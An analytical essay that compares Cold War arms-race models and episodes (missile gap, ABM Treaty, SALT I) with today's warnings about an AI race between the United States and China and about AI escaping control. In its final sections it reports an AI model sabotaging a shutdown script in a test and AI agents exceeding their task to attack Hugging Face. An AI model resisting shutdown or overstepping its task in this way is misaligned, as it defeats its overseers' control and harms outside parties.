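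In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser argued that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation. Two governments can read the evidence correctly and still end up in an arms race because neither has enough evidence to trust the other.

In Kydd's model, the governments in the example might build trust in two steps. Suppose they play twice, with lower stakes the first time, and each sees only a one-in-five chance that the other is peaceful. In a single game at full stakes, both would arm. In the two-step game, a peaceful government will show restraint in the second round only if its rival did so in the first.

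An ambitious government might fake restraint in the first round to exploit its rival in the second. If the stakes are the same in both rounds, faking loses it 1 in the first and gives it a one-in-five chance of gaining 2 in the second, an average gain of 0.4. Faking is therefore worthwhile only if the first-round stakes are less than 40 per cent of the second-round stakes.

A peaceful government loses less by showing restraint in the first round. The loss is 0.6 at full stakes and the average later gain is again 0.4, so the risk is worth taking if the first-round stakes are below about 67 per cent of full stakes. Between 40 and 67 per cent, only a peaceful government will show restraint. Restraint at lower stakes doesn't show that a government is peaceful, and at higher stakes it is too dangerous even for a peaceful one.

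People do not use these signals as well as the model predicts. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory experiment, peaceful players recognised each other best when first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd expected, but they cooperated much less often than his theory predicts, especially when they began with little trust. Even the most credible signals left them quite uncertain. Yarhi-Milo adds that leaders and intelligence agencies in the same country may disagree about which signals count, because personal biases and organisational interests affect what they notice.

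### Soviet responses to American programmes

The dates of decisions are the best available check on whether one side was responding to the other:

| American or NATO step | What the Soviet Union did | Was it a response? |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961: Kennedy asks for more missiles | Approved the UR-100 in March 1963 and had 982 by 1970 | Probably in part |
| 1967: the American ICBM force stops growing | Went from 858 ICBM launchers in 1969 to 1,601 in 1975 | No sign that it returned the restraint |
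| March 1983: Reagan proposes missile defences | Approved two programmes in July 1985, made up mostly of existing projects | Mostly in name |
| November 1983: American missiles begin to arrive in Europe | Left the talks and put more missiles in Eastern Europe | Yes |
| 1986: the MX enters service | Continued with mobile missiles begun in 1977 and 1979 | Not unless Moscow had anticipated the MX |

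Each model explains only part of the missile gap. The American buildup after Sputnik was partly a response to Soviet missiles that did not exist. Khrushchev boasted of an imaginary lead to gain influence, as the deterrence model expects of an ambitious rival. But his boasts also frightened the United States into arming, as the spiral model predicts. The Gaither panel's advice to put bombers on alert made sense under both models, since it made the United States less vulnerable to a surprise attack without giving Moscow much new reason for fear. The 600 ICBMs the panel recommended were harder to justify if Soviet leaders mainly wanted security.

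The Cuban Missile Crisis supports the deterrence model in the short run and the spiral model afterwards. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles when he faced stronger American forces. The Soviet Union then built far more missiles than American officials expected, though the humiliation in Cuba was only one of several reasons for the buildup.

Khrushchev's motives are harder to classify. Jervis cites research suggesting that he wanted the missiles in Cuba partly to pressure the Western powers in Berlin, which was an offensive purpose. But he wanted concessions over Berlin largely to support the weak East German government and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which was defensive. Whether a historian sees an aggressor or a frightened state therefore depends on how far back they trace his motives.

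### Harold Brown's remark

The Soviet buildup after 1967 is the hardest case for the spiral model to explain. According to Arms Control Wonk (2014), Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defence, said that the Soviet Union added weapons both when the United States did and when it slowed down. A retired officer in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* recalled a stronger version, in which American cuts led the Soviet Union to build more. Both versions are second-hand. Building at the same pace whatever Washington did would mean that the Soviet Union was not responding to American policy, while building faster after American cuts would mean that it was taking advantage of them.

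Brown's remark was a reply to the popular theory that the arms race was a chain of action and reaction. Paul Warnke, who ran Carter's arms control agency, compared the superpowers to apes on a treadmill. Wohlstetter had already dismissed the theory in 1974 as a "portentous tautology". He had a point, because almost any new missile can count as a reaction to something if any delay is allowed.

Launcher numbers are weaker evidence than they look, however. The United States stopped adding ICBMs, but from 1970 it put three warheads on many of its Minuteman missiles, so a Soviet planner who counted warheads saw the American threat growing. The Soviet Union also had China to consider. These facts can explain some of the Soviet buildup, but they do not show that the Soviet Union would have stopped arming if the United States had.

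Brown did not claim to know what Soviet leaders wanted. In a 1977 interview reported in NZPA's *Soviet defence build-up ‘may mislead leaders’*, he saw a "potential danger" that the Soviets were preparing to fight a nuclear war as well as to deter one. He said he was not sure their political leaders knew either.

### Programmes with their own momentum

If Brown was right that Soviet leaders did not know, the explanation may lie inside the Soviet system. Podvig attributes most of the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s to industrial momentum. Jervis says the Soviet army in Europe kept its offensive posture because few civilian leaders knew much about it and Brezhnev did not want to challenge the generals.

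This is a problem for both models, because each assumes that a rival's next move depends on what the other side does. A government that cannot control its own arms industry will keep building whether its rival arms or shows restraint. From outside, it looks just like the ambitious government in the worked example, which arms whatever happens. But it may have no plan to attack, and threats will not stop its arms production any better than concessions will.

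Momentum on one side can still start a spiral on the other. Whatever the reason Soviet tank divisions prepared to attack Western Europe, NATO governments had to plan for the worst. Jervis writes that this pushed the United States to build larger strategic forces and develop more ways of using them, which then threatened the Soviet Union. Team B similarly treated weapons that partly reflected the interests of design bureaus as evidence of a plan to win a nuclear war.

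Soviet military spending in the late 1970s is also hard to reconcile with either model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown* (2017) notes that the American buildup usually credited to Reagan began under Carter. On the spiral model, Soviet spending should have grown faster in response, but CIA analysts later concluded that its growth had slowed from about 1976. Deterrence by the American buildup cannot explain the slowdown, which began before Carter took office. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* discusses evidence that Soviet leaders had limited military spending well before Gorbachev. They had also ruled out sending troops into Poland in 1980–81 because they thought it beyond their means, at a time when the window of vulnerability was supposed to be making them bolder.

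Moscow's response to the Strategic Defense Initiative does not fit either model well. Soviet leaders protested constantly, as frightened leaders would, but they built little in reply, and the programme did not clearly force them to make concessions.

### What Soviet leaders wanted

Jervis concludes that fear drove the nuclear competition more than ambition did, at least after the Soviet Union gained a secure ability to retaliate in the mid-1960s. He finds that leaders on both sides had "nightmares of inferiority" and did not seek superiority to coerce each other. The Soviet archives open to scholars in 2001 contained no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, let alone for a first strike on the United States. Those archives were incomplete, but they support the spiral model of the nuclear arms race better than they support Nitze's view.

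He does not extend this judgment to the whole Cold War. Soviet leaders believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help, so they would not have been content with the status quo. Stalin was cautious mainly where he expected strong resistance. He approved the North Korean invasion of 1950 because he was convinced that the United States would not fight, a decision the deterrence model explains well. A government could therefore be right that Soviet leaders wanted to expand their influence but wrong that they wanted a nuclear war or thought they could win one.

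### The Euromissiles and Gorbachev's concessions

The Euromissile dispute comes closest to a spiral with visible steps. Soviet deployment of the SS-20 led to NATO's 1979 decision, and the first American deployments led the Soviets to place more missiles in Eastern Europe. Each side could describe its own steps as defensive. The air alert of November 1983 suggests that some Soviet commanders took the American threat seriously.

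The end of the dispute is harder to assign to one model. The deterrence model can explain why Moscow accepted in 1987 roughly what it had refused in 1981, but not why NATO's firmness produced no concessions until Gorbachev came to power.

Gorbachev's concessions had the features of a costly signal. A government planning to threaten Western Europe would have lost a useful weapon by signing the INF Treaty, and much of its secrecy by admitting American inspectors. The stakes were much lower than at Reykjavik, because the treaty left the Soviet Union with thousands of long-range warheads to protect it if Gorbachev was wrong about Reagan.

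The American response is also open to dispute. The United States destroyed its own missiles of this kind, which looks like reciprocity. But revisionist historians, as Jervis describes them, argue that the United States met Gorbachev's later concessions with further demands until the Soviet Union fell apart. By the deterrence model's test, that would make the United States the ambitious power. Jervis thinks American motives were essentially defensive. He also doubts that better diplomacy could have ended the Cold War earlier, because it ended only after Gorbachev had abandoned the idea that world politics was a class struggle.

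## What separated fear of the rival from fear of shared catastrophe

Some nuclear alarms ended in agreements, which neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model explains. The difference between fear of the rival and fear of a war that would ruin both sides might explain why. If so, the first fear should have led governments to build weapons, and the second to accept limits. The last row of the table adds a contrasting case, the missile defence debate that ended in two agreements in 1972.

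| Case | What people feared | Where the danger lay | Did they think the rival shared the fear? | Remedy one side could buy alone | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber and missile gaps | A Soviet lead in long-range weapons | Soviet intent | Rarely considered | More bombers and missiles, bombers on alert | American buildup |
| Gaither Report | Surprise attack; later, an unstable arms race | Soviet intent, then the race itself | Barely discussed | Alert bombers, missiles, shelters | Part of the buildup, no shelter programme |
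| Cuban Missile Crisis | War by miscalculation; in Moscow, another humiliation | War itself; American strength | Yes, about war | None against miscalculation; missiles against humiliation | Hotline and test ban; Soviet buildup |
| Team B | A Soviet plan to fight and win | Soviet intent | No | American strength, with no weapon named | A darker public view of Soviet aims |
| Window of vulnerability | Loss of ICBMs, then coercion | Soviet intent | No | The MX, hidden or in silos | 50 MX missiles |
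| Euromissiles | Coercion, a disarming strike, or war in Europe | Intent for governments, war itself for protesters | Only after the 1983 war scare | New missiles | Buildup, then the INF Treaty |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Nuclear war and dependence on retaliation | War itself | Yes, by 1986 | A shield | A large research programme |
| Missile defence debate, 1967–1972 | A race that would leave both sides no safer | The race, and each side's next weapons | Doubtful in 1967, clearer by 1970 | None the rival could not offset | ABM Treaty and SALT I |

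### The hard cases

The proposition fits the missile gap and the window of vulnerability well. It fits the Gaither panel less well. The panel feared both the rival and a shared catastrophe, but it estimated costs only for measures against a Soviet attack, because that was the danger it knew how to spend money on.

After the Cuban missile crisis, fear of miscalculation led to the hotline, while Soviet fear of another humiliation strengthened the case for more missiles. This fits the proposition that fear of shared catastrophe leads to restraint and fear of the rival leads to buildup, but only if the crisis counts as two cases, because the same Soviet leaders acted on both fears within months.

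The Strategic Defense Initiative is the clearest counterexample. Reagan dreaded nuclear war whoever started it, and he responded with a new weapons programme that he refused to trade away.

Reagan and the Gaither panel both believed that the United States could make itself much safer without Soviet help. This belief may predict a buildup better than either fear does. It explains the split result of the Cuban crisis, because a government could build missiles alone but needed other countries' cooperation to stop fallout from their tests or prevent a misunderstanding. It also fits Eisenhower's decisions to protect his bombers but not to build shelters, which he doubted could make a nuclear war tolerable.

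A buildup does not require this belief, however. The Scowcroft commission recommended the MX after conceding that its silos were vulnerable, partly to give Moscow a reason to negotiate. McNamara chose 1,000 Minutemen partly because he feared Congress. Explaining a buildup by this belief also risks circular reasoning, because people who want a weapon tend to convince themselves that it will work. The best evidence is therefore a judgement that an official wrote down before the decision, preferably against his own political interest.

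### McNamara's case against a shield

McNamara made such a judgement in late 1966. The Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American one called Nike-X. Congress had voted about $168 million that the administration had not requested to prepare for production. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara examined two versions of the system. One would defend 25 cities for about $10 billion and the other 50 cities for about $19 billion, and he expected the final costs to be much higher. He then estimated how many Americans would die in a Soviet first strike in 1976:

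| American programme | Deaths if Moscow did not respond | Deaths if Moscow added missiles |
|---|---|---|
| No city defence | 100 million | – |
| Defence of 25 cities | 15 million | 90 million |
| Defence of 50 cities | 10 million | 75 million |

The last column gives the figures if Moscow added 200 mobile missiles to overcome the smaller system, or 650 to overcome the larger one. McNamara thought Moscow would have to add them. If the United States struck first, the larger system would reduce the number of Americans killed in Soviet retaliation from 80 million to 5 million, and no government that relied on retaliation could accept that.

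McNamara assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a deterrent much as Americans did, an assumption Team B later called mirror-imaging. But his argument did not depend on their being peaceful, because an aggressive government would also replace missiles that enemy defenses had made useless. His best evidence was that the United States, partly as a hedge against a large Soviet ABM system, had sped up a new submarine missile, Poseidon, and decided to put three warheads on the new Minuteman III.

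He was less convincing when he called the Soviet response a "virtual certainty". By his own figures, the cost of responding depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they needed to threaten. If 22 million was enough, they could offset each dollar of American spending with 25 cents of their own. If they wanted 66 million, they would have to spend about $1.67 for each American dollar, a heavy burden for their smaller economy.

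McNamara put the argument to the public in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that 400 warheads of about a megaton each could kill more than a third of the Soviet population, and that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. He believed Moscow was not seeking a first-strike capability, but he called the question "in a sense -- irrelevant", because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate whatever Soviet leaders intended. American intelligence agencies had argued about Soviet intentions since 1960, and the policy McNamara proposed did not depend on settling that dispute.

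McNamara then announced that the United States would build a limited ABM system against China. In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, Halperin (2011) considers the speech the most puzzling event in the affair. Domestic politics is part of the explanation. According to a State Department history, McNamara had told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system. But he had also recommended a light system in 1966, to stop a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch and to protect some Minuteman missiles. In the San Francisco speech, he also said that an agreement with Moscow was still urgent (*U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, 1967).

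### From Kosygin's objection to Soviet agreement

Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at first found the American argument repugnant. In London in February 1967 he asked the British prime minister what kind of philosophy "concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way". According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he said that if every country perfected its defences, nuclear war would be "neutralized". Reagan made a similar argument sixteen years later. But Kosygin admitted that defences were costly and led the other side to build more offensive weapons. He predicted that any money saved on defences would go into offensive weapons.

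In June Kosygin met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, McNamara explained why missile defences were destabilising to a Kosygin whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused". Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary of the exchanges, shows that Kosygin objected mainly to limiting defences while leaving offensive weapons alone. Johnson and McNamara replied that they wanted to discuss both. Johnson repeatedly asked for a time and place, but Kosygin answered that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 25 June also records him complaining about competing demands on the Soviet budget, so he had his own reasons to want to save money.

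Moscow agreed to talks a year later, and Johnson announced this on 1 July 1968. A broadcast from that year, reprinted in Bill Downs CBS's *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), credited McNamara. A Soviet diplomat's recollection, published by the PIR Center (2024), supports this. He recalled that the Soviet view was "Defense is moral and offense is immoral" until American reasoning eventually reached the leadership.

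Soviet analysts were reaching similar conclusions. Milne describes a 1968 study by the missile industry's main research institute, whose director told a defence ministry council that "the war cannot be won", whichever side struck first. Around 1972 a military institute found that if each side used only 2 per cent of its arsenal, it would be difficult to go on fighting. Soviet officials also doubted their own missile defences. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) cites an August 1970 CIA paper reporting that Moscow had cut back its system, probably because a large attack could overwhelm it.

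The Soviet negotiating position suggests a less high-minded motive. In December 1970 Moscow proposed limiting ABMs first and offensive weapons later, the arrangement Kosygin had condemned at Glassboro. By then the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, and University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* explains that an agreement on ABMs alone would have let it keep doing so. Soviet negotiators also worried about the American ABM system. Even leaders who rejected their analysts' conclusions could sign a treaty that stopped the United States from building a better missile defense than theirs.

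### How Washington came to sign

President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, at first did not share McNamara's view. In May 1969 Kissinger advised that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", because a ban would help Soviet missiles get through in retaliation for an American first strike. He thought a president facing heavier retaliation might be less resolute in a crisis. He and Nixon proposed a new version of the system, called Safeguard, mainly to defend Minuteman silos and to use in bargaining.

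Others had accepted mutual vulnerability by then. Former vice president Hubert Humphrey argued in February 1969 that both countries already had enough weapons to deter each other and that a shield would start another round of building (Minnesota Historical Society, *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*). In August the Senate split evenly over Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Senators worried about the arms race, but they also doubted that the system would work and distrusted the arms industry.

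In April 1970 the administration offered to limit each side to defending its capital. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them get money for Safeguard. But the Soviet delegation was interested. Congress was even less likely to pay for a large system once it learned that Moscow would accept a very small one, and by mid-1971 an agreement was hard to avoid.

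Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed each country two missile defence sites, one for its capital and one for a field of ICBMs, and the two countries reduced this to one site each in 1974. The treaty banned systems based at sea, in the air or in space. It also banned nationwide defences, so neither government could legally protect most of its people from the other's missiles.

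### What SALT I left open

The companion agreement on offensive weapons, usually called SALT I, was much weaker. For five years it froze ICBM launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and it capped submarine missiles. It did not restrict bombers, accuracy or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had been testing MIRVs since 1968, and officials at the State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban them. Gerard Smith, the agency's director, warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, Kieninger (2016) argues that Nixon and Kissinger refused a ban because they hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority.

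Kissinger combined the two ways of thinking when he briefed senators in June 1972. He said the superpowers' ability to destroy each other had created "a sort of interdependence for survival", and he also assured them that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement did. The Soviet Union put its effort where Kosygin had predicted. It began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 ICBM warheads a year, and Nitze based his scenario on this buildup.

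The administration had a reasonable defence of SALT I. In *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), officials pointed out that the agreement stopped no American offensive programme then under way, while the Soviet Union was in full production and the United States could not have competed in missile numbers until 1978. They wanted critics to compare SALT I with having no agreement. This answers the complaint that the Soviet Union got higher ceilings, but not the case for banning MIRVs before either side depended on them.

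The belief that one side can make itself safe alone fits this outcome fairly well. Governments gave up shields that the other side could overwhelm and kept the weapons they still hoped would give them an advantage. The two-fears proposition fits less well, because Burr writes that Nixon's officials valued the treaty as something that might check the Soviet missile threat, so fear of the rival led them to accept restraint.

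### Parity, satellites, cost and leadership

Numerical parity is the most common alternative explanation. The Soviet Union had closed the gap in ICBMs by 1970, and its leaders could negotiate without confirming their inferiority. This helps explain why they agreed to talk in 1968 and not in 1964, when an American official first raised the idea of giving up large ABM systems. It explains American consent less well, since Nixon wanted to regain superiority. The superpowers also signed the test ban when the United States was far ahead, so parity was not necessary for every limit.

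Satellites made the 1972 agreements possible. Analysts could count silos and large radars in photographs, so neither government had to admit inspectors. They could not see how many warheads were inside a missile, which made a MIRV ban harder to verify. But good surveillance alone did not cause restraint. The United States built most of its Minuteman missiles after satellites had disproved the missile gap.

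Cost explains more. McNamara thought a full shield would eventually cost $40 billion, and by 1972 the Vietnam War had made Congress reluctant to pay for another arms race. Cost also helps to explain why MIRVs escaped limits, since they were a cheap way to add warheads to existing missiles. But McNamara told senators that the country could afford a shield and that he opposed it because "the Soviets would take action to offset it", according to Papers Past's *U.S. Nuclear Power*. It is therefore hard to separate the shield's price from its expected futility as reasons for restraint. Reagan's programme suggests that a high price alone will not deter a president who expects the shield to work.

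Leadership mattered less in 1972 than in 1963 or 1987. A few weeks before the summit, Nixon told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT. He signed anyway because Congress would not give him the alternative.

### What eight cases can establish

Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since the cases are not independent. For example, SALT I did not limit MIRVs, which helped create the window of vulnerability. Nitze took part in several of the episodes and, according to Cornell University Press, also supported Safeguard. Seven of the eight episodes are well known because an alarm led to weapons or demands for them, while scares that faded without a new programme seldom get a name. The table therefore cannot show how often fear of a rival leads to a buildup.

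A few cases are enough, though, to disprove a universal rule. Reagan's programme shows that horror of nuclear war does not guarantee restraint, and the 1972 agreements show that two governments can limit weapons while still fearing each other.

A fairer test of the belief about safety would be a case without parity, satellites or large savings. The 1963 test ban comes closest, but it covered only nuclear tests, so it cannot show whether the same reasoning would have limited missiles.

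## Which pattern current warnings about AI resemble

In 2025 and 2026 politicians, executives and researchers warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could decide the balance of power between the United States and China, or escape human control. Many of them asked for exceptional measures. Scholars of international relations call this securitization: presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures that people would not otherwise accept. Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, developed the idea with colleagues in the 1990s. In their account a speaker succeeds if the audience accepts the claim, whether or not the threat is real. Calling a warning threat inflation, by contrast, requires evidence that the danger is smaller than the speaker claims.

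The Cold War cases suggest sorting current warnings about AI by where the speaker thinks the danger comes from and by whether one country could carry out the remedy alone.

### The race that must be won

In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. President Trump's AI plan, released that July, is titled *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Like Vance, he stressed opportunity over safety when he spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said the United States would let nobody "control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',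 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Trump's remarks about AI describe a prize more than a threat, so they fit securitization poorly. Kennedy told voters in 1960 that the country was in danger because it had fallen behind, whereas Trump says it is ahead and should enjoy the benefits.

Fear of the rival is much clearer in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. Dodge and Hochberg complain that Trump's plan mentions China only twice and ignores its political aims. They believe that Chinese and American goals for the world order are fundamentally at odds, that China is planning to invade Taiwan, and that AI will greatly increase the power of whichever state leads. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, software and expertise while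 building its own systems as fast as it can, because they think "going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way" to keep a military advantage.

In this argument, as in those about the missile gap and the window of vulnerability, the danger comes from the rival's intentions, and one side can remedy it without the other's consent. Some American officials hold a milder version. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, says that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Cipher Brief reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI Acceleration Strategy for the armed forces in January 2026.

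### How large the American lead is

In 1960 Americans feared that they were behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Today almost everyone who compares the United States and China thinks the United States leads in AI and fears that it could lose the lead. A closer parallel is therefore late 1961, when American officials knew they were ahead in missiles and kept building.

Analysts usually measure the American lead as the number of months since American models first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Suppose American models scored 40 on a test in January and 60 in July, and a Chinese model scores 40 in July. The lead is six months. If American models then improve twice as fast and the lead stays at six months, the difference in scores grows from 20 points to 40. The difference in ability can therefore grow while the lead in months holds steady, or remain unchanged while the lead shrinks.

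Recent estimates also compare different things:

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Two leading Chinese open-weight models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, November 2026 | The most advanced models in general | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Scott Bessent, November 2026 | Chips | "Probably many years" |

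The first estimate comes from a British government body that tests advanced models and does not sell them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Analysts can therefore test Chinese open-weight models directly, which American analysts in 1959 could not do with Soviet missiles. Chinese competition in AI is real, unlike the hundreds of Soviet ICBMs that Americans feared at the time.

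But the institute warned against generalising from cyber tasks to other abilities. The estimate also covers only published models. Chinese companies may have better ones they keep private, and American companies have unreleased models too.

Amodei's figure appears in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic account of an essay he published on 30 November. His company, which makes the Claude models, competes with Chinese developers and wants stricter limits on the chips they can buy. That is a reason to treat his figure with caution, though it overlaps with the British range.

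Measuring the American lead in months also invites the missile-gap error of treating the possible as probable, because it shows only how close China is to catching up. China would have to catch up, move ahead, turn better models into military power and then decide to use that power against the United States. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also matter.

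Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, argues in The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage moves to whichever side deploys them faster and connects them to its command systems. A three-month lead in models could then disappear quickly. If he is right, the United States could have the better model and still be weaker militarily. His argument supports faster military adoption more than a faster race to build the next model.

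The evidence about Chinese conduct is better than the evidence Americans had about Soviet missile production. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty companies and government bodies. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself, and roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. This shows that people working for the Chinese state will use AI against other countries, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan to dominate them.

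Several groups gain from alarm about China. Chip restrictions would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies, and he and Dodge want the government to promote American and allied industry. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, profits when companies race to buy computing power but loses sales when Washington restricts exports. These interests don't settle how close China is. The British estimate is the most useful of the three because the institute has the least to gain from its conclusion.

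War on the Rocks describes a long history of American worry about military "gaps", of which the missile gap is the best-known false alarm. Past false alarms are a reason to check new warnings, but the checks so far suggest that Chinese AI developers are months behind, not years. The weak part of the race argument is the claim about what a lead would allow either government to do.

### The case against AI arms control

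The United States and the Soviet Union signed several treaties while distrusting each other, so even a sincere fear of China would not rule out a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg give three reasons why AI is different.

The first problem is verification. The same model can write a legal brief and then help with a computer attack, and an inspector would see no change in what its owner possesses. Dodge and Hochberg think no treaty could cap any of the resources that matter: computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity.

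The second is unequal compliance. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty against American companies, and the Chinese Communist Party to let Chinese companies ignore it. They also think China is behind in models and in the hardware to run them, so a general slowdown would help China, especially if China cheated.

Third, they say arms control has failed before. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles without consequences, and the Soviet Union had a very poor record of keeping its agreements. They also say President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, sometimes helped other countries' weapons programmes.

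The verification problem is the most serious of the three. Satellites could count Soviet missile silos but could not see the warheads inside the missiles, and an AI model is more like the warheads. Yet Dodge and Hochberg also want strict controls on chips, which require knowing where the chips go. They call hardware the most visible input, although they report serious gaps in enforcement. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through rented computing. If governments could track large collections of chips well enough to deny them to a rival, some of the same methods could help to verify a limit. A treaty would be harder to enforce than export controls, though, because a seller can refuse a sale without entering a Chinese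 data centre, while treaty inspectors might need access to one.

Warnings that rivals would break an AI treaty rely on a one-sided history. The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which supports these warnings, but it also destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under the INF Treaty.

Their reading of Chinese motives is hard to test. They treat China's interest in international rules as a plan to cheat and to slow the country in the lead, but they could equally have taken a refusal to discuss rules as proof of ambition. Acheson treated Soviet objections to the NATO treaty in the same way.

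Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude wrote most of their survey of the current state of AI, including the account of the espionage campaign and the argument about verification, and that they edited it. The survey's facts are therefore worth checking against another source, though Claude's authorship does not make the argument wrong.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short open letter expressing concern about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Researchers call the extreme form recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human help.

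The letter asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI progress, and it does not mention a rival that must lose. The signatories write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this (Fortune, 2026), and that people "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their reasoning that no company or country can slow the field alone.

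The letter's signatories fear a shared catastrophe and do not think one side can make itself safe alone. Their view resembles the thinking behind the ABM Treaty more than anything said during the missile gap, though it is at an earlier stage. The 1963 test ban covered only tests that its negotiators could detect, and the signatories ask governments to find out what they could detect in AI before deciding what to limit.

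Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do. If that were true, inspectors would be little help, because a company that knew its competitors had stopped would still gain by racing. The letter makes more sense if the companies are like the peaceful governments in Kydd's game, which arm only out of distrust, because better verification can then change what they do. It is hard to know which description is right. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has publicly agreed on the need to slow down, but he could easily say so even if he meant to keep racing.

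Warnings of a shared danger can also be exaggerated, so they should face the same tests. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, which know things about their systems that outsiders cannot check, as the Air Force did with its list of suspected missile sites, but some of it is public. In May 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran an artificial test in which it arranged to shut down an OpenAI model called o3. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100, according to Dodge and Hochberg. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents went beyond their task in an evaluation and attacked a real target, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

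Both show that AI systems sometimes act against their instructions, but the claim that one will build its own successor and escape control remains a forecast. Amodei himself says that AI cannot yet carry out full recursive self-improvement.

A mistaken forecast would do limited harm because the letter asks only for research and preparation. If the danger proved imaginary, governments would have paid for some unnecessary monitoring tools. By contrast, the Kennedy administration responded to a missile gap that did not exist by building more missiles, which gave Moscow a further reason to build its own.

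Others who fear a shared danger want national action. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence". An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so her proposal would reduce only the danger that comes from American developers.

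### Amodei's two aims

Amodei has wanted both speed and caution for some time. In January 2026, he wrote that democracies had to outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. His June essay called for mandatory testing by outsiders and, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, presented AI as a strategic weapon of nation-states.

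By September, Amodei put more weight on caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, because AI had begun to help build its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He warned, in what resembles a worst-case estimate, that within six to twelve months a more capable group of misbehaving agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

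The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

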